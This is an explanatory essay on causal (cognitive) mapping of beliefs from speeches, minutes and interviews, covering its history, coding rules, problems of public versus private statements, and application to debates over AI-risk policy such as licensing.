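# Mapping causal beliefs about AI risk from documents: what fifty years of cognitive mapping teach

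## What a causal map of beliefs is and where the method came from

A causal map is a diagram of what a person or group says causes what. Each point stands for a cause or an effect, and each arrow stands for the speaker's claim that one influences another. Political scientists, who usually call the diagram a cognitive map, have drawn such maps since the 1970s from speeches, minutes and interviews, often because they had no other access to the leaders they wanted to study. Management researchers adopted the method almost at once, and programme evaluators followed. Language models can now do much of the slow work of coding text, and several projects map what people believe about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and the policies that might reduce them.

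### Concepts, links and signs

An invented example shows the parts. An official tells a parliamentary hearing that a licensing rule would slow the release of new AI models, that rushed releases cause accidents, and that accidents are bad for everybody. A coder, the person or program that turns text into a map, would draw this:

licensing rule —(−)→ pace of releases —(+)→ accidents —(−)→ general interest

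The four items are concepts, and the three arrows are links. Together the links form a path, a chain from one concept to another. The coder has already made a judgement by treating "the release of new models" and "rushed releases" as one concept, the pace of releases. Without that judgement, the path would break in the middle.

Every link has a sign. *Comparative Cognitive Mapping Guidelines* (Van Esch and Joosen, 2015), a manual for a European project on crisis leadership, uses three: a plus if the speaker thinks the cause raises the effect, a minus if the cause lowers it, and a 0 if the speaker explicitly says that it makes no difference. The sign shows the direction of the influence, not whether anyone welcomes it. The manual's worked example is the map of Geert Wilders, leader of the Dutch Party for Freedom. In Wilders's account, the European Union causes a loss of sovereignty, which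 forces the Netherlands to pay more into the European budget, which requires higher taxes, which deepen the recession. All four links carry a plus, even though Wilders is condemning the EU. Many people who draw their own maps confuse direction with approval. They draw a minus arrow from "the actions of the banks" to "recession" when they mean that the banks made the recession worse, although formally the arrow means that the banks reduced it.

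The last concept in the official's map, the general interest, is a utility concept, which stands for what is good or bad overall. Coders use one whenever a speaker calls something good, harmful or in everyone's interest. They can then work out what the speaker should think of any concept that leads to it by counting the minus signs along the path. An even number means that the starting concept serves the general interest, and an odd number means that it harms it. The official's path has two, so licensing serves the general interest, although the official never said so. If any link on the path is a 0, coders can't draw a conclusion from that path.

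An arrow marked 0 means the speaker denied an influence, while a missing arrow means only that the speaker did not mention one, so it should not be read as disbelief. Most possible links are missing from any map. A list of 30 concepts allows 1,740 signed links (30 × 29 ordered pairs, each with a plus or a minus). *Exploring EU public opinion with cognitive mapping* (van Esch and Snellens, 2025) analysed maps of the euro crisis by 504 Dutch citizens, who drew between one and 21 links each.

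Maps of real speeches are much larger than the official's. Van Esch's software package cognitivemapr includes a sample map of a speech on the euro crisis that Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, gave in April 2011. It has 84 concepts and 115 causal or utility claims. Nearly a third of those claims lead straight into the utility concept, "benefit of all". That concept has 30 separate arrows connected to it, and no other concept has more than eight. The longest path is five steps. So in much of what the coder found, Rutte calls something good or bad for everyone without giving a mechanism. One speech proves little about politicians in general, but it shows that a public statement may not contain a long, explicit chain of reasoning.

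### Axelrod's programme and what grew out of it

The idea that people are guided by an internal map of their surroundings is older than the method. *Causal mapping for evaluators* (Powell, Copestake and Remnant, 2023) traces it to the psychologist Edward Tolman in 1948 and to George Kelly's 1950s theory of the personal constructs through which people interpret events. In the edited volume *Structure of Decision* (1976), the political scientist Robert Axelrod turned the idea into a procedure for analysing documents. A cognitive map in Axelrod's sense covers only a decision maker's stated beliefs about one problem, not their whole world view.

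Axelrod and the other contributors wanted to know whether policy makers act in line with the beliefs they state, and whether a map drawn from earlier material could be used to forecast what they would do next. This required a rule for deriving choices from a map. Under the basic rule, a decision maker with several policy options should pick one whose total effect on the utility concept is positive. The total effect is the combined sign of all the paths from the option to that concept. If a leader chose an option with a negative total effect, either the choice went against the stated beliefs or the map was wrong. Signs alone cannot rank two options that are both positive, so a simulation procedure in one of the book's appendices adds a further decision rule for such cases.

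Formal decision analysis requires a probability and a value for each outcome, and people in committee meetings seldom supply either. They say that a treaty will provoke a neighbour, or that a subsidy will help farmers. Cognitive mapping needs only the sign of each influence, so it can use such sentences as they stand. Axelrod also distinguished the approach from ordinary content analysis, which is essentially a way of counting. The unit of a cognitive map is the relation between two concepts, and how often a speaker mentions either of them is secondary.

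The five empirical studies in Axelrod's volume cover deliberately varied subjects: the deliberations of a British cabinet-level committee in 1918, the American Constitutional Convention, Syria's intervention in Jordan in 1970, commuter transport and the international control of the oceans. In an appendix, Margaret Tucker Wrightson set down the full rules for coding documents so that other researchers could repeat the work. Fred Roberts described how to build a map from questionnaires instead.

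Coding by hand was slow, and much of the later work in political science went into developing software and comparing maps. Young (1996), in *Cognitive Mapping Meets Semantic Networks*, presented WorldView, a program that stores beliefs as a semantic network, in which arrows can represent relations besides causation. Researchers can use it to merge synonyms into one concept, pool several texts and calculate how much two maps differ. Europe's monetary union then became the most common subject. Van Esch (2014), in *Exploring the Keynesian–Ordoliberal Divide*, studied the economic ideas of French and German leaders during the euro crisis. *Collaborative leadership in EMU governance* studies how far the leaders involved in four episodes of the union's history shared the same beliefs. Van Esch and Snellens (2022), in *How to ‘measure’ ideas*, compared maps of Rutte's beliefs and those of the Dutch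 central bank governor, Klaas Knot, with the government's policy.

Management researchers worked in parallel, with somewhat different aims. In 1977 Michel Bougon and colleagues interviewed members of the Utrecht Jazz Orchestra, asked each which factors influenced which, and combined the answers into an average map of the organisation. Colin Eden and colleagues built maps with groups of managers to help them solve their own problems, and cared less about whether the result was accurate research. *Comparative Causal Mapping and CMAP3 Software in Qualitative Studies* (Laukkanen, 2012) describes a program for comparing different people's maps. Evaluators took up the method to find out whether a programme had worked. Powell and colleagues explain that evaluators collect accounts from many participants, code each claim that one thing led to another, and look for pathways from the programme to its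 supposed results.

Two related techniques also infer how leaders think from what they say. Operational code analysis profiles a leader's general beliefs about the nature of politics and the right way to act in it, whereas a causal map records specific claims about a specific problem. *Is there method in our madness* (Young and Schafer, 1998) reviews operational code analysis as a research programme of its own. Integrative complexity coding scores how many considerations a person distinguishes and how far the person connects them, regardless of which causes and effects are at issue. *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (Suedfeld, 2010) reviews its history. Complexity coding and cognitive mapping can complement each other, and *A Cognitive Analysis of Japan's 1941 Decision for War* (Levi and Tetlock, 1980) applied both to that decision.

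### Statement, belief and world

The arrow from "pace of releases" to "accidents" in the official's map could mean that the official said rushed releases cause accidents, that the official believes this, or that rushed releases actually do cause accidents. A coder can check the first meaning against the transcript, but the other two need evidence from outside the text. Much of the trouble with causal maps comes from mistaking one of these meanings for another.

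Powell and colleagues focus on how mappers move from describing beliefs to making claims about the world. They call this the Janus dilemma, after the Roman god with two faces, because the mapper studies what people think causes what but often also wants to conclude what does cause what. They trace this shift in the history of fuzzy cognitive maps, which attach numerical strengths to the links so that a computer can run the map as a simulation. Bart Kosko, who introduced them in 1986, started from Axelrod's work and meant to model what else a person should accept if they accept certain links. Powell and colleagues observe that, in practice, users of the technique now care more about predicting the world than about anybody's thinking. The arithmetic can be identical for both purposes, but the output means different things. Running such a simulation on the beliefs of fifty AI researchers shows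 what those beliefs imply, which is a forecast about AI only if the researchers are right.

Powell and colleagues' own solution is to treat a map as a store of evidence. An evaluator then asks how many sources mention a path from a programme to an outcome, directly or through intermediate steps, and how many of those sources are reliable. They caution that strong evidence for a link doesn't show that the effect is large, since a hundred people may report an effect that all of them consider slight.

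This solution suits evaluation better than AI risk. A farmer who says that extra cash paid for more seed is reporting something that happened on the farm, and fifty such reports from different places are stronger evidence than one. Speakers on AI risk often disagree about events that nobody has witnessed, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Fifty people who make the same claim about such an event may all have read the same book, so counting them shows how widespread the claim is but little about whether it is true.

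A person's statements may not show what they believe. Van Esch and Joosen point out that a speech may reflect its writer's views rather than the speaker's, that an interviewer may steer the answers, and that politicians choose their words for effect. The leaders in their project matter because of their public role, so they map the public argument, whatever the leaders privately think. This is defensible, provided that the researcher does not later describe the result as the leaders' beliefs.

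People also may not have a finished map to reveal. Powell and colleagues suspect that people carry around small pieces of causal knowledge and assemble them when a situation calls for it, such as when a researcher asks questions. If so, two interviews with the same person could produce different maps even if that person hadn't changed their mind.

Pooling claims from several speakers makes the problem worse. Suppose that a pig farmer received compensation for diseased animals and so had more cash, and that a wheat farmer had more cash and so bought more seed. A merged map would show a path from pig disease payments to seed purchases. Neither farmer claimed this, and it may be true of neither, since the first link holds for pig farmers and the second for wheat farmers. Powell and colleagues, who give this example, consider this perhaps the most important challenge for causal mapping. A map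 can fairly be called a group's view if the group agreed on it in discussion, but less so if a researcher assembled it from separate interviews.

### Why map beliefs about AI risk

People who disagree about AI risk tend to state their disagreement as a conclusion, either a probability of disaster or a yes or no to a policy. Comparing two conclusions doesn't show which step in the reasoning made them differ. Van Esch and Snellens similarly criticize opinion surveys on the European Union for separating each attitude from the beliefs around it. Researchers now also study the disagreement over AI itself. In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg, Karger, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) explored how much the two sides can achieve through adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposed views investigate a question together.

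A map can locate the step where two people disagree. A second invented official might agree that licensing would slow releases and that accidents harm everybody, but think that slower releases by careful companies would leave the field to careless ones and so cause more accidents. This official's middle link has a minus where the first official's has a plus. The path now contains three minus signs, so licensing comes out as harmful. The officials share every concept and the other two links, so the middle link is the crux, the claim their disagreement depends on. Evidence about what careless companies do when careful ones slow down could help resolve it, but further argument about how bad accidents are would not.

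Analysts can make the same comparison between laboratories, governments or schools of thought, or between one speaker's statements in different years. They can also test a policy under rival assumptions. Suppose both officials accept that compulsory reporting of near misses would reduce accidents directly. On both maps, that policy has a path with two minus signs, so both officials should favour it without having to settle who is right about licensing.

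Signs alone cannot always show a policy's overall effect. A third official might hold both views, believing that licensing prevents some accidents by slowing reckless releases and causes others by giving careless companies an advantage. One path from licensing is then positive and the other negative. People seldom say how large they expect an effect to be, and unless this official does, the map cannot show whether licensing would be worth it.

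## Choosing the speakers and the documents

Before collecting any text, a researcher has to decide whether to map the position someone takes in public or the belief they hold in private. Take the official who told a parliamentary hearing that licensing would prevent accidents by slowing the release of AI models. The hearing transcript is the right document for mapping the government's public case, even if a junior civil servant drafted every answer, but it is weak evidence of what the official believes. Letters, notes or a candid interview would be better for that.

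The decision also determines what counts as a distortion. If the official exaggerates the danger of accidents to win votes, the exaggeration will make a map of private belief wrong, but it belongs in a map of the public case. If a clerk leaves half a sentence out of the transcript, both maps will be less accurate. Van Esch and Joosen, who map public positions, accept party manifestos and newspaper columns as well as speeches.

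### Japan's decision for war

Levi and Tetlock studied how a crisis affects the way leaders think. Earlier researchers had found that the thinking of government decision makers gets worse in crises that end in war. They blamed stress, which they thought made people process information more simply. Levi and Tetlock tested this explanation by applying both Axelrod's cognitive mapping and integrative complexity coding to translated records of what key Japanese policy makers said in 1941.

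Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003), in *Assessing Integrative Complexity at a Distance*, describe the usual complexity scale, which runs from 1 to 7. A paragraph scores 1 if the speaker sees only one side of an issue, and 3 if the speaker recognises at least two sides without connecting them. It scores 5 if the speaker connects them, for instance by naming a trade-off, and 7 if the speaker also explains the connections with a general principle.

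Levi and Tetlock found only weak evidence that the Japanese leaders spoke more simply late in the crisis than early in it, as would be expected if stress simplifies thinking. But their statements were significantly less complex in the Liaison conferences, where they formulated policy, than in the Imperial conferences, where they presented it to the Emperor for approval.

A researcher who overlooked the type of meeting could easily mistake a difference between Imperial and Liaison conferences for a change in the leaders' thinking. Their thinking could seem to have collapsed under stress if the researcher compared an early Imperial conference with a late Liaison conference, or to have matured if the researcher compared an early Liaison conference with a late Imperial one.

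Suedfeld and colleagues review evidence that suggests two reasons for the gap. People score higher when they have had time to prepare, and written statements tend to score higher than spoken ones. In several experiments, students also reasoned in more complex ways when they expected to discuss their ideas with someone whose opinions they didn't know, or to have an expert judge them. A minister explaining an agreed policy to the Emperor has had time to prepare and faces a powerful listener, so the score could rise without any change in what the minister thinks about war.

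One person's integrative complexity scores can vary widely. The Confederate general Robert E. Lee's score fell from 4.60 at the battle of Antietam to 1.50 at Spotsylvania, as his army weakened, then rose higher than before once he had decided to surrender. *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* therefore treats integrative complexity as a measure of thinking in a specific situation at a specific time. The same caution applies to causal maps. Labelling a map "Mark Rutte's beliefs" assumes that Rutte would have stated much the same links on another day to another audience, so "Mark Rutte's speech of April 2011" is a safer label.

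### Public and private statements

Psychologists call it impression management when people adjust what they say to affect an audience. A leader might speak bluntly to look firm, or weigh both sides to look reasonable. The rival explanation is that people's speech roughly reflects their thinking.

Suedfeld and colleagues describe a way to test the two explanations. If a crisis simplifies leaders' thinking, they should sound simpler both in private and in public. If they only want to look firm, they should sound simpler only in public. Two studies found the difference between public and private statements that impression management predicts, and three did not. One of the two is Levi and Tetlock's, although even the Imperial conferences it studied were hardly public. The other covers President Kennedy's inner circle during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

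The five studies split three to two, which can't settle the matter, and they all measure complexity rather than what the speaker claims. A chief executive could argue in public that licensing prevents accidents and in private that it causes them, with just as many qualifications. The complexity scores would match although the maps contradicted each other. Even a clear finding of equal complexity would therefore give a mapper only limited reassurance that public and private maps agree.

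Operational code analysis comes closer to the content of beliefs, since it profiles how hostile or cooperative a leader believes the political world is. *The Operational Code of John F. Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Marfleet, 2000) compared Kennedy's public statements with newly released private material and found evidence that he was belligerent in private at the start of the crisis. The study covers only one leader in one crisis, but a map drawn only from public speeches could miss this kind of difference.

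Even the private records of the Cuban missile crisis are not entirely unguarded. Kennedy secretly taped the meetings with his advisers. Welch and Blight point out in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the tapes are notably candid because hardly anyone else in the room knew about them. Kennedy did know, so his own words are the hardest to treat as unguarded. Suedfeld and colleagues note that important people may also want to impress colleagues in a confidential meeting, or write a diary with future readers in mind, and that at the extreme people try to impress themselves. They add that the impression management explanation becomes impossible to refute when stretched this far. A more practical approach is to record, for each text, whom the speaker expected to hear or read it.

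There is also evidence that leaders do not always put on an act when it would help them. Suedfeld and colleagues report that the complexity of an attacker's statements consistently drops before a surprise attack, even though the attacker has good reason to sound thoughtful and open to compromise. They find no such drop in the victim's statements.

Governments themselves seem to give public statements less weight than private ones. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* applies machine learning to more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–1963 to find out what shaped the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Private statements influenced that view more than public ones, which were noisier, and actions influenced it more than either. However, the study measures what American officials concluded, which may not be what Soviet leaders intended. The private statements were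 also messages to an adversary, so Soviet leaders had an audience to impress in private too.

A map of public positions, like those van Esch and Joosen draw, avoids the problem and can be enough for prediction. Suedfeld and colleagues observe that when leaders' statements become less complex during an international crisis, it may be a sign that war is near, whether the leaders have stopped seeing the other side's point or are only pretending they have.

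A map of a speaker's public argument is not enough to resolve a disagreement. Suppose a chief executive publicly argues that licensing would leave the field to careless companies, but privately opposes it because of the cost. The map would identify the effect on careless companies as the crux. Evidence on that question might persuade the executive's audience without changing the executive's mind.

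### Ghostwriters, translators and minute-takers

Many texts that carry a leader's name have several authors. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*, a historian of the missile-crisis tapes recalls telling a television company that Kennedy's letters to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev were really written by a committee.

Suedfeld and colleagues think that ghostwriting does less damage than this suggests. Leaders often write much of an important statement themselves, correct the drafts by hand, give the writer firm guidelines or choose writers who think as they do. Studies that scored the complexity of a leader's personal letters and public statements from the same period found no significant difference. But practice varies. The Czech president Václav Havel wrote all his own material, while officials write the speeches of Japanese prime ministers.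 Anyone mapping a speaker's private beliefs should find out how that speaker's texts are written.

Translation does not seem to change complexity scores. Researchers have scored statements in Russian, German, Hungarian, French and Spanish alongside their official English versions and found no significant differences. Suedfeld and colleagues see no reason to expect a different result for non-European languages, but these tests did not include any. Levi and Tetlock worked from translated Japanese, one of the untested languages. Translation can also change a causal map more easily than a complexity score. A translator who renders "accidents followed the rushed releases" as "the rushed releases led to accidents" adds a causal link without making the sentence more complex.

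Gibson (2022), in *Minutes of History*, compared minutes and notes of four meetings of the US National Security Council with recordings that Presidents Kennedy and Nixon secretly made. All the minute-takers kept some of what people had said, dropped some and reworded some. Sometimes they added words that nobody had spoken, occasionally to clear up an ambiguity. For a meeting on Vietnam in October 1963 that lasted about 28 minutes, the council's secretary took three pages of handwritten notes and later wrote the formal minutes from them. Because minute-takers had to leave something out, they could also leave out evidence of disagreement.

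Any of these changes can alter a map. Rewording can introduce a causal verb, and leaving out an objection can make opposed views look like agreement. Note-taking may have affected the Japanese result in a similar way. If a note-taker condensed the open discussion of a Liaison conference but copied out the prepared statements of an Imperial one, the discussion would look simpler in the record than it was.

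Recordings have gaps as well. President Kennedy controlled the tape recorder, and because he arrived late at one of the missile-crisis meetings that Gibson studied, he recorded only about 19 minutes of it. At another, he switched the machine off for part of the discussion, and the released recording lacks an intelligence briefing for national security reasons. Participants' recollections can't fill such gaps reliably. Experiments suggest that people forget much of a conversation within minutes, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later exaggerated his part in arguing for restraint.

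### Reading documents or asking people

A researcher who can reach the people concerned can ask them for their maps. In the pairwise method, respondents judge whether each concept on a list influences each of the others. In the freehand method, they choose the concepts they consider relevant and draw the arrows themselves. The pairwise method soon becomes laborious. At ten seconds a judgement, a list of 30 concepts would take almost two and a half hours.

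*Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field* (Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown, 2004) compared pairwise judgement with freehand drawing. Pairwise judgement produced more elaborate maps, but participants found it more difficult, less engaging and less representative. The additional links could be beliefs that people hold but wouldn't think to mention, or answers they made up because someone asked. The participants' own doubts suggest that at least some of the links were made up, and Van Esch and Joosen recommend the freehand method partly for this reason.

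One advantage of pairwise judgement over freehand drawing and documents is that respondents consider every pair, so a missing arrow means they saw no influence.

*Comparative Cause Mapping of Organizational Cognitions* sets out a procedure for interviewing several managers so that their answers can be compared. The researcher then translates each manager's wording into standard concepts and links. If every manager has had the chance to discuss the same subject, a link that only one of them leaves out is more informative than a link missing from a speech. However, the interviewer has helped to decide what the map is about.

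Comparing maps made by different methods is risky. Van Esch and Joosen compared Geert Wilders's map with maps drawn by people who vote for his party. Wilders argues that having the euro leads to more poverty, whereas the voters drew arrows meaning that it leads to less. The voters may have drawn a minus to show that they disapproved of poverty, not that the euro reduces it. Van Esch and Joosen therefore advise against giving respondents concepts that are negative in themselves. A survey on AI should ask what affects "the safety of AI systems" rather than what affects "accidents".

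### Texts about AI risk

A researcher could draw a different map of the same person's beliefs from each source. The head of an AI company, for example, might publish a long essay, testify to a legislature, post on a forum, appear on podcasts, and send colleagues messages that later come out in a lawsuit.

The essay will probably give the fullest map, because its author had time to connect the claims. But staff and lawyers may have revised it, and regulators, investors and possible recruits will read it. That makes it strong evidence of the company's public position but weaker evidence of what its head believes.

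Testimony combines a prepared opening statement with answers that are more spontaneous and depend on the questions. If a legislator asks whether licensing would protect large companies from competition and the witness says yes, the coder has to decide whether to credit the witness with the legislator's causal claim. It makes sense to code opening statements and answers separately, just as Levi and Tetlock separated the two kinds of conference. Coders should also check the official transcript against a video if they can. Gibson cites a comparison of British parliamentary records with audio recordings, which found that the official reporters had left out hedges such as "I think". Leaving out a hedge may make a worry about AI risk look like a forecast.

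Forum posts are usually the author's own work, and many set out an argument at length. But they tend to address readers who share the author's assumptions, so an author may skip steps that an outsider would need. A coder who doesn't know the field will then find gaps in a causal path that regular readers can fill in themselves. Frequent posters also may not be typical of people who work on AI, so a map pooled from their posts represents beliefs on the forum and may not represent those of the wider field.

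Podcasts offer hours of fairly spontaneous, fully recorded speech, and at least one study has used them to map disagreement about AI risk. But the host chooses the subjects, and a friendly host may never raise the objection that would draw out the guest's reasoning.

Messages disclosed in court come closest to private speech, but they are a poor sample of it. Lawyers select the ones that help their case. Colleagues leave out what they both know, so a causal link missing from a short message means even less than one missing from a speech. And people who expect lawsuits may write with a judge in mind, much as statesmen may write their diaries for posterity.

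The speaker's position matters as much as the type of text. Suedfeld and colleagues report that people who attack an established policy generally express themselves more simply than people in power who defend one. Canadian members of parliament in the governing party gave more complex speeches than those in the opposition. In a dispute over logging in British Columbia, the provincial government and its scientists showed more complexity than either the environmental activists or the timber companies. One explanation is that the government had to balance two goals, while each of the other sides could argue for just one. A campaigner against AI development may produce a smaller and simpler map than a regulator, but this wouldn't show that the campaigner understands the subject less well.

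Researchers also need a rule for choosing among a speaker's many statements, or they will tend to pick the famous ones. Suedfeld and colleagues explain that coders in complexity research first identify all the available paragraphs that can be scored, then draw at least five at random for each person and period. Mappers can also list everything available and draw at random, but they should draw whole documents, because a causal path that starts in one paragraph may end in another.

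Many people who work on AI are easier to reach than prime ministers, so a researcher can sometimes combine the approaches by drawing a map from documents and asking the speaker to correct it. If the speaker won't take part, the researcher can still compare public and private texts, as long as the map records the source of each link. If the company head's essay has a plus from licensing to safety and the disclosed messages have no such link, perhaps the subject never came up with colleagues. If the messages have a minus, the executive's public and private statements contradict each other.

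## Turning sentences into causal links

A coder reads the documents sentence by sentence, looking for claims that one thing influences another. Political scientists still work from the rules that Margaret Wrightson wrote for the appendix to Axelrod's volume. *Cognitive Mapping Coding Manual* (van Esch, Joosen and colleagues, 2016) restates those rules for a study of the euro crisis and notes where it departs from them. The study's coders coded speeches by political and financial leaders by hand. According to *Deliverable 3.2*, they produced 58 maps with 6,034 links among 557 concepts, or about a hundred links per map.

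### From sentence to arrow

Wrightson's rules break each causal claim into a cause concept, a linkage and an effect concept. The linkage is usually a verb, so coders look for verbs more than nouns. In "licensing slows releases", "slows" supplies both the arrow and its minus sign. The coder keeps the speaker's wording as far as possible at this stage, and records a claim each time the speaker makes it, even if it contradicts another claim.

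A concept has to be something that can vary. "Financial stability" qualifies because it can be great or small, but "the Netherlands" does not. In a text about AI, "OpenAI's spending on safety testing" could be a concept, but not "OpenAI" itself.

Coders draw an arrow to the utility concept only when the speaker doesn't specify the benefit or harm. If an official says that licensing would help small companies make money, the arrow goes to "small companies' profits", but if the official says only that it would be good for the country, the arrow goes to "benefit of the country". A noun can also express an unspecified benefit or harm. When a speaker says that a government pursues a policy "at the peril of France", the coder draws a minus arrow from the policy to "benefit of France" and does not create a concept called "peril".

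Good record-keeping lets other people check these decisions. In *Developing Causal Map Codebooks to Analyze Policy Recommendations*, Deegan designed a procedure for coding 97 recommendations on flood policy that a US government committee made after the 1993 Midwest floods. The coder assigns a letter to each passage that supports a link, then enters the cause, effect, direction and supporting quotation in a table. The coder puts any added words in square brackets. If the text doesn't settle one of the coder's questions, the coder answers "not clear" instead of guessing.

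### Coding two speakers

Suppose Speaker A tells a conference: "Competition between labs shortens safety testing. Less testing means more undetected misalignment, which raises the chance of catastrophe. Licensing would slow competition, but it would also push work to secretive developers, who test less." Here, "labs" are companies that develop AI, and "misalignment" means an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

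Speaker B, who is more worried about governments, says, "Rivalry between states speeds capability work, which intensifies the rivalry. Licensing labs at home does nothing about that." Capability work is research that makes AI systems more powerful.

A coder could turn the two statements into ten links:

| Link | Words in the text | Cause | Sign | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | "Competition between labs shortens safety testing" | competition between labs | − | safety testing |
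| A2 | "Less testing means more undetected misalignment" | safety testing | − | undetected misalignment |
| A3 | "which raises the chance of catastrophe" | undetected misalignment | + | catastrophe |
| A4 | "Licensing would slow competition" | licensing | − | competition between labs |
| A5 | "it would also push work to secretive developers" | licensing | + | work by secretive developers |
| A6 | "who test less" | work by secretive developers | − | safety testing |
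| A7 | "catastrophe" | catastrophe | − | general interest |
| B1 | "Rivalry between states speeds capability work" | rivalry between states | + | capability work |
| B2 | "which intensifies the rivalry" | capability work | + | rivalry between states |
| B3 | "Licensing labs at home does nothing about that" | licensing | 0 | rivalry between states |

Some of these links take almost no interpretation. A1 and A4 have a subject, a verb and an object, and the verb gives the sign. In A2, the speaker says less of one thing means more of another, so the sign is minus. The coder names the concept "safety testing" rather than "less testing" so that A1, A2 and A6 all connect to the same concept.

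A6 takes more work because Speaker A only describes the secretive developers and never says what happens to testing overall. The coder has to infer that if work moves to developers who test less, there will be less testing. For A7, the coder relies on the word "catastrophe". Speaker A doesn't say that a catastrophe would be bad for everyone, but people use the word only for bad events.

The word "that" in Speaker B's last sentence could refer to the rivalry, the capability work or the feedback between them. The table treats it as the rivalry. If B meant the capability work, B would be claiming that licensing has no effect on the pace of AI research, which Speaker A might well dispute. Under Wrightson's rules, the coder looks back through the text for what a pronoun refers to and writes it in brackets, which at least lets readers see the choice.

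Speaker B's map has no utility concept, so it contains no judgement of good or bad. A coder who has heard B speak before may be sure that B considers the rivalry dangerous, but B doesn't say so in these two sentences, and the rules therefore leave it out. A researcher who wants such a judgement in the map needs more text from B.

### Hard cases in wording

Speaker B's "does nothing" is easy to code because it denies an influence, so the link gets a 0. Some negations are understatements and are harder to code. In one of Van Esch and colleagues' examples, a minister was always grumpy, which "did not improve" the mood among the euro countries' finance ministers. The phrase literally denies only an improvement, but the manual gives the link a minus because the speaker means that the mood got worse.

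Two negatives in a sentence can also express a positive link. "Greece cannot secure debt reduction without Germany's support" means that German support helps Greece to reduce its debt. The sentence also mentions the effect before the cause, so a coder who followed the word order would draw the arrow backwards. Similarly, "we can't have safe AI without international inspections" should be coded as a positive link from inspections to safe AI.

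Conditional sentences usually contain a causal claim. Deegan treats any explicit or implied "if/then" statement as a link, so "if governments license labs, competition will slow" gives the same arrow as A4. Van Esch and colleagues also code "would" statements as ordinary links, such as a prediction that speculators will target Italy, which "would increase" Italy's borrowing costs. This matters for AI risk because people mostly discuss policies that nobody has adopted and events that haven't happened. Hypotheticals about the past can be coded the same way. "If the lab had tested for another month, it would have found the fault" supports a minus arrow from testing to undetected faults, although the arrow doesn't show that the lab stopped testing too early.

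When a speaker names two causes together, the coder must decide whether they are one concept or two. Wrightson's rule is to split a joint concept only if the speaker treats its parts as separate elsewhere in the text. If an essay always mentions "secrecy and haste" together, they form one concept. If it also discusses secrecy alone, the coder draws an arrow from each. For "either/or" claims, the coder draws an arrow from each alternative, as long as each can produce the effect without the other.

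A list of effects can describe a chain or separate branches. Take the sentence "licensing will slow releases, reduce accidents and restore public trust". The speaker may mean that slower releases reduce accidents and that fewer accidents restore trust. Or licensing may produce each effect separately, for instance because the public trusts licensed companies whatever their accident record. Van Esch and colleagues face the same choice with a sentence about Italy's budget, and choose the chain because "economic logic" supports it. Coders of AI-risk texts can rely less on the logic of the subject, because speakers often disagree about it. A coder who chooses the more plausible reading may put their own theory of AI risk into the speaker's map.

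The same danger arises with implied links. Under Wrightson's test, a link counts if the thrust of a passage implies it, even if the grammar does not. For example, a speaker who calls leaving the euro the most dangerous idea the Greeks could have implies that leaving would be bad for Greece. But the more coders know about a speaker, the more likely they are to find claims that aren't there. Wrightson suggested ignoring links that cross from one section of a text to another. Van Esch and colleagues doubt this would solve the problem. They have two people code every text independently, and they accept a link across sections only if it has an explicit cause, linkage and effect.

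Some sentences only look causal. In "Since the new model came out, complaints have risen," the word "since" may just mean "after." Under Wrightson's rules, coders leave such sentences out unless there is clear evidence that the speaker means a cause. They also leave out definitions, such as "Misalignment is when a system pursues the wrong goals." Deegan lets coders add links from their own knowledge of the field, but only in a separate copy of the map, where the added links appear as dotted lines with references to the literature.

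Speakers often report other people's claims, which they may not share. If the speaker rejects the claim, the coder records only the rejection. If the speaker agrees with it, the coder records it once, as the speaker's own. Otherwise, the coder has to judge whether the speaker has adopted it. Essays on AI risk can spend pages on an opponent's argument before answering it, so a coder who doesn't notice whose argument it is could attribute the opponent's beliefs to the author. For newspaper opinion pieces, Van Esch and colleagues keep every position but record whether it belongs to the author, an ally or an opponent. That would also suit an AI-risk essay if the aim is to map the debate and not just one author's views.

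Coders can also distort a map by deciding that some links are irrelevant. Wrightson allowed them to drop such links. Van Esch and colleagues do not, because people understand the euro crisis in so many different ways. Their only exception is for remarks about the event where the speaker is talking. Van Esch's stricter rule is safer for AI risk, because a coder who thought of licensing as purely domestic might discard Speaker B's whole argument.

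Van Esch and colleagues differ most from Wrightson on probability. Under her rules, "the speech may calm the markets" gives a positive link. Van Esch and colleagues leave such links out because they want only relations that the speaker regards as actual. They treat words such as "may", "could", "likelihood" and "chance of" as signs of a merely probable relation.

Applied literally, their rule would delete A3 from Speaker A's map, because A says that undetected misalignment "raises the chance of" catastrophe. Nothing would then connect testing, competition or licensing to the harm A worries about. The rule would also reward overconfidence, since a speaker who hedged nothing would keep every link while one who hedged every claim would have an almost empty map. Wrightson's version is better for AI risk, provided the coder records the hedge. The coder can also distinguish doubt about the influence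 itself ("misalignment may cause a catastrophe") from doubt only about the outcome ("misalignment raises the chance of a catastrophe").

### Negative concepts and negative arrows

People who draw their own maps often put a minus arrow to "recession" when they mean that something made the recession worse. Van Esch and Joosen compare pairing a negative concept with a negative arrow to using a double negative in a survey question, which respondents also tend to misread. The colours in their drawing software may add to the confusion, because respondents draw positive influences in green and negative ones in red, and it is easy to read green as good and red as bad.

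A survey designer can leave negative concepts off the list, but coders of documents can't. They have to stay close to the speaker's words, and texts on AI risk are full of accidents, misuse and catastrophes. Trained coders are less likely to confuse direction with approval, but they can still get signs wrong when they rename a concept. Suppose a coder replaces "safety testing" in Speaker A's map with "lack of safety testing". The signs of A1, A2 and A6 must all change from minus to plus. If the coder changes A1 but forgets A2, the map will show Speaker A claiming that competition between labs reduces undetected misalignment. Reading each arrow aloud as "more of this leads to more of that" or "more of this leads to less of that" catches most such mistakes.

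### Coding without signs

Some mappers, including Powell and colleagues in the working paper *Minimalist coding for causal mapping*, think links shouldn't have signs at all. In their scheme, a link records only that X influenced Y, with the supporting quotation and the source's identity. It has no sign or strength, and the concepts don't have to be things that can go up or down.

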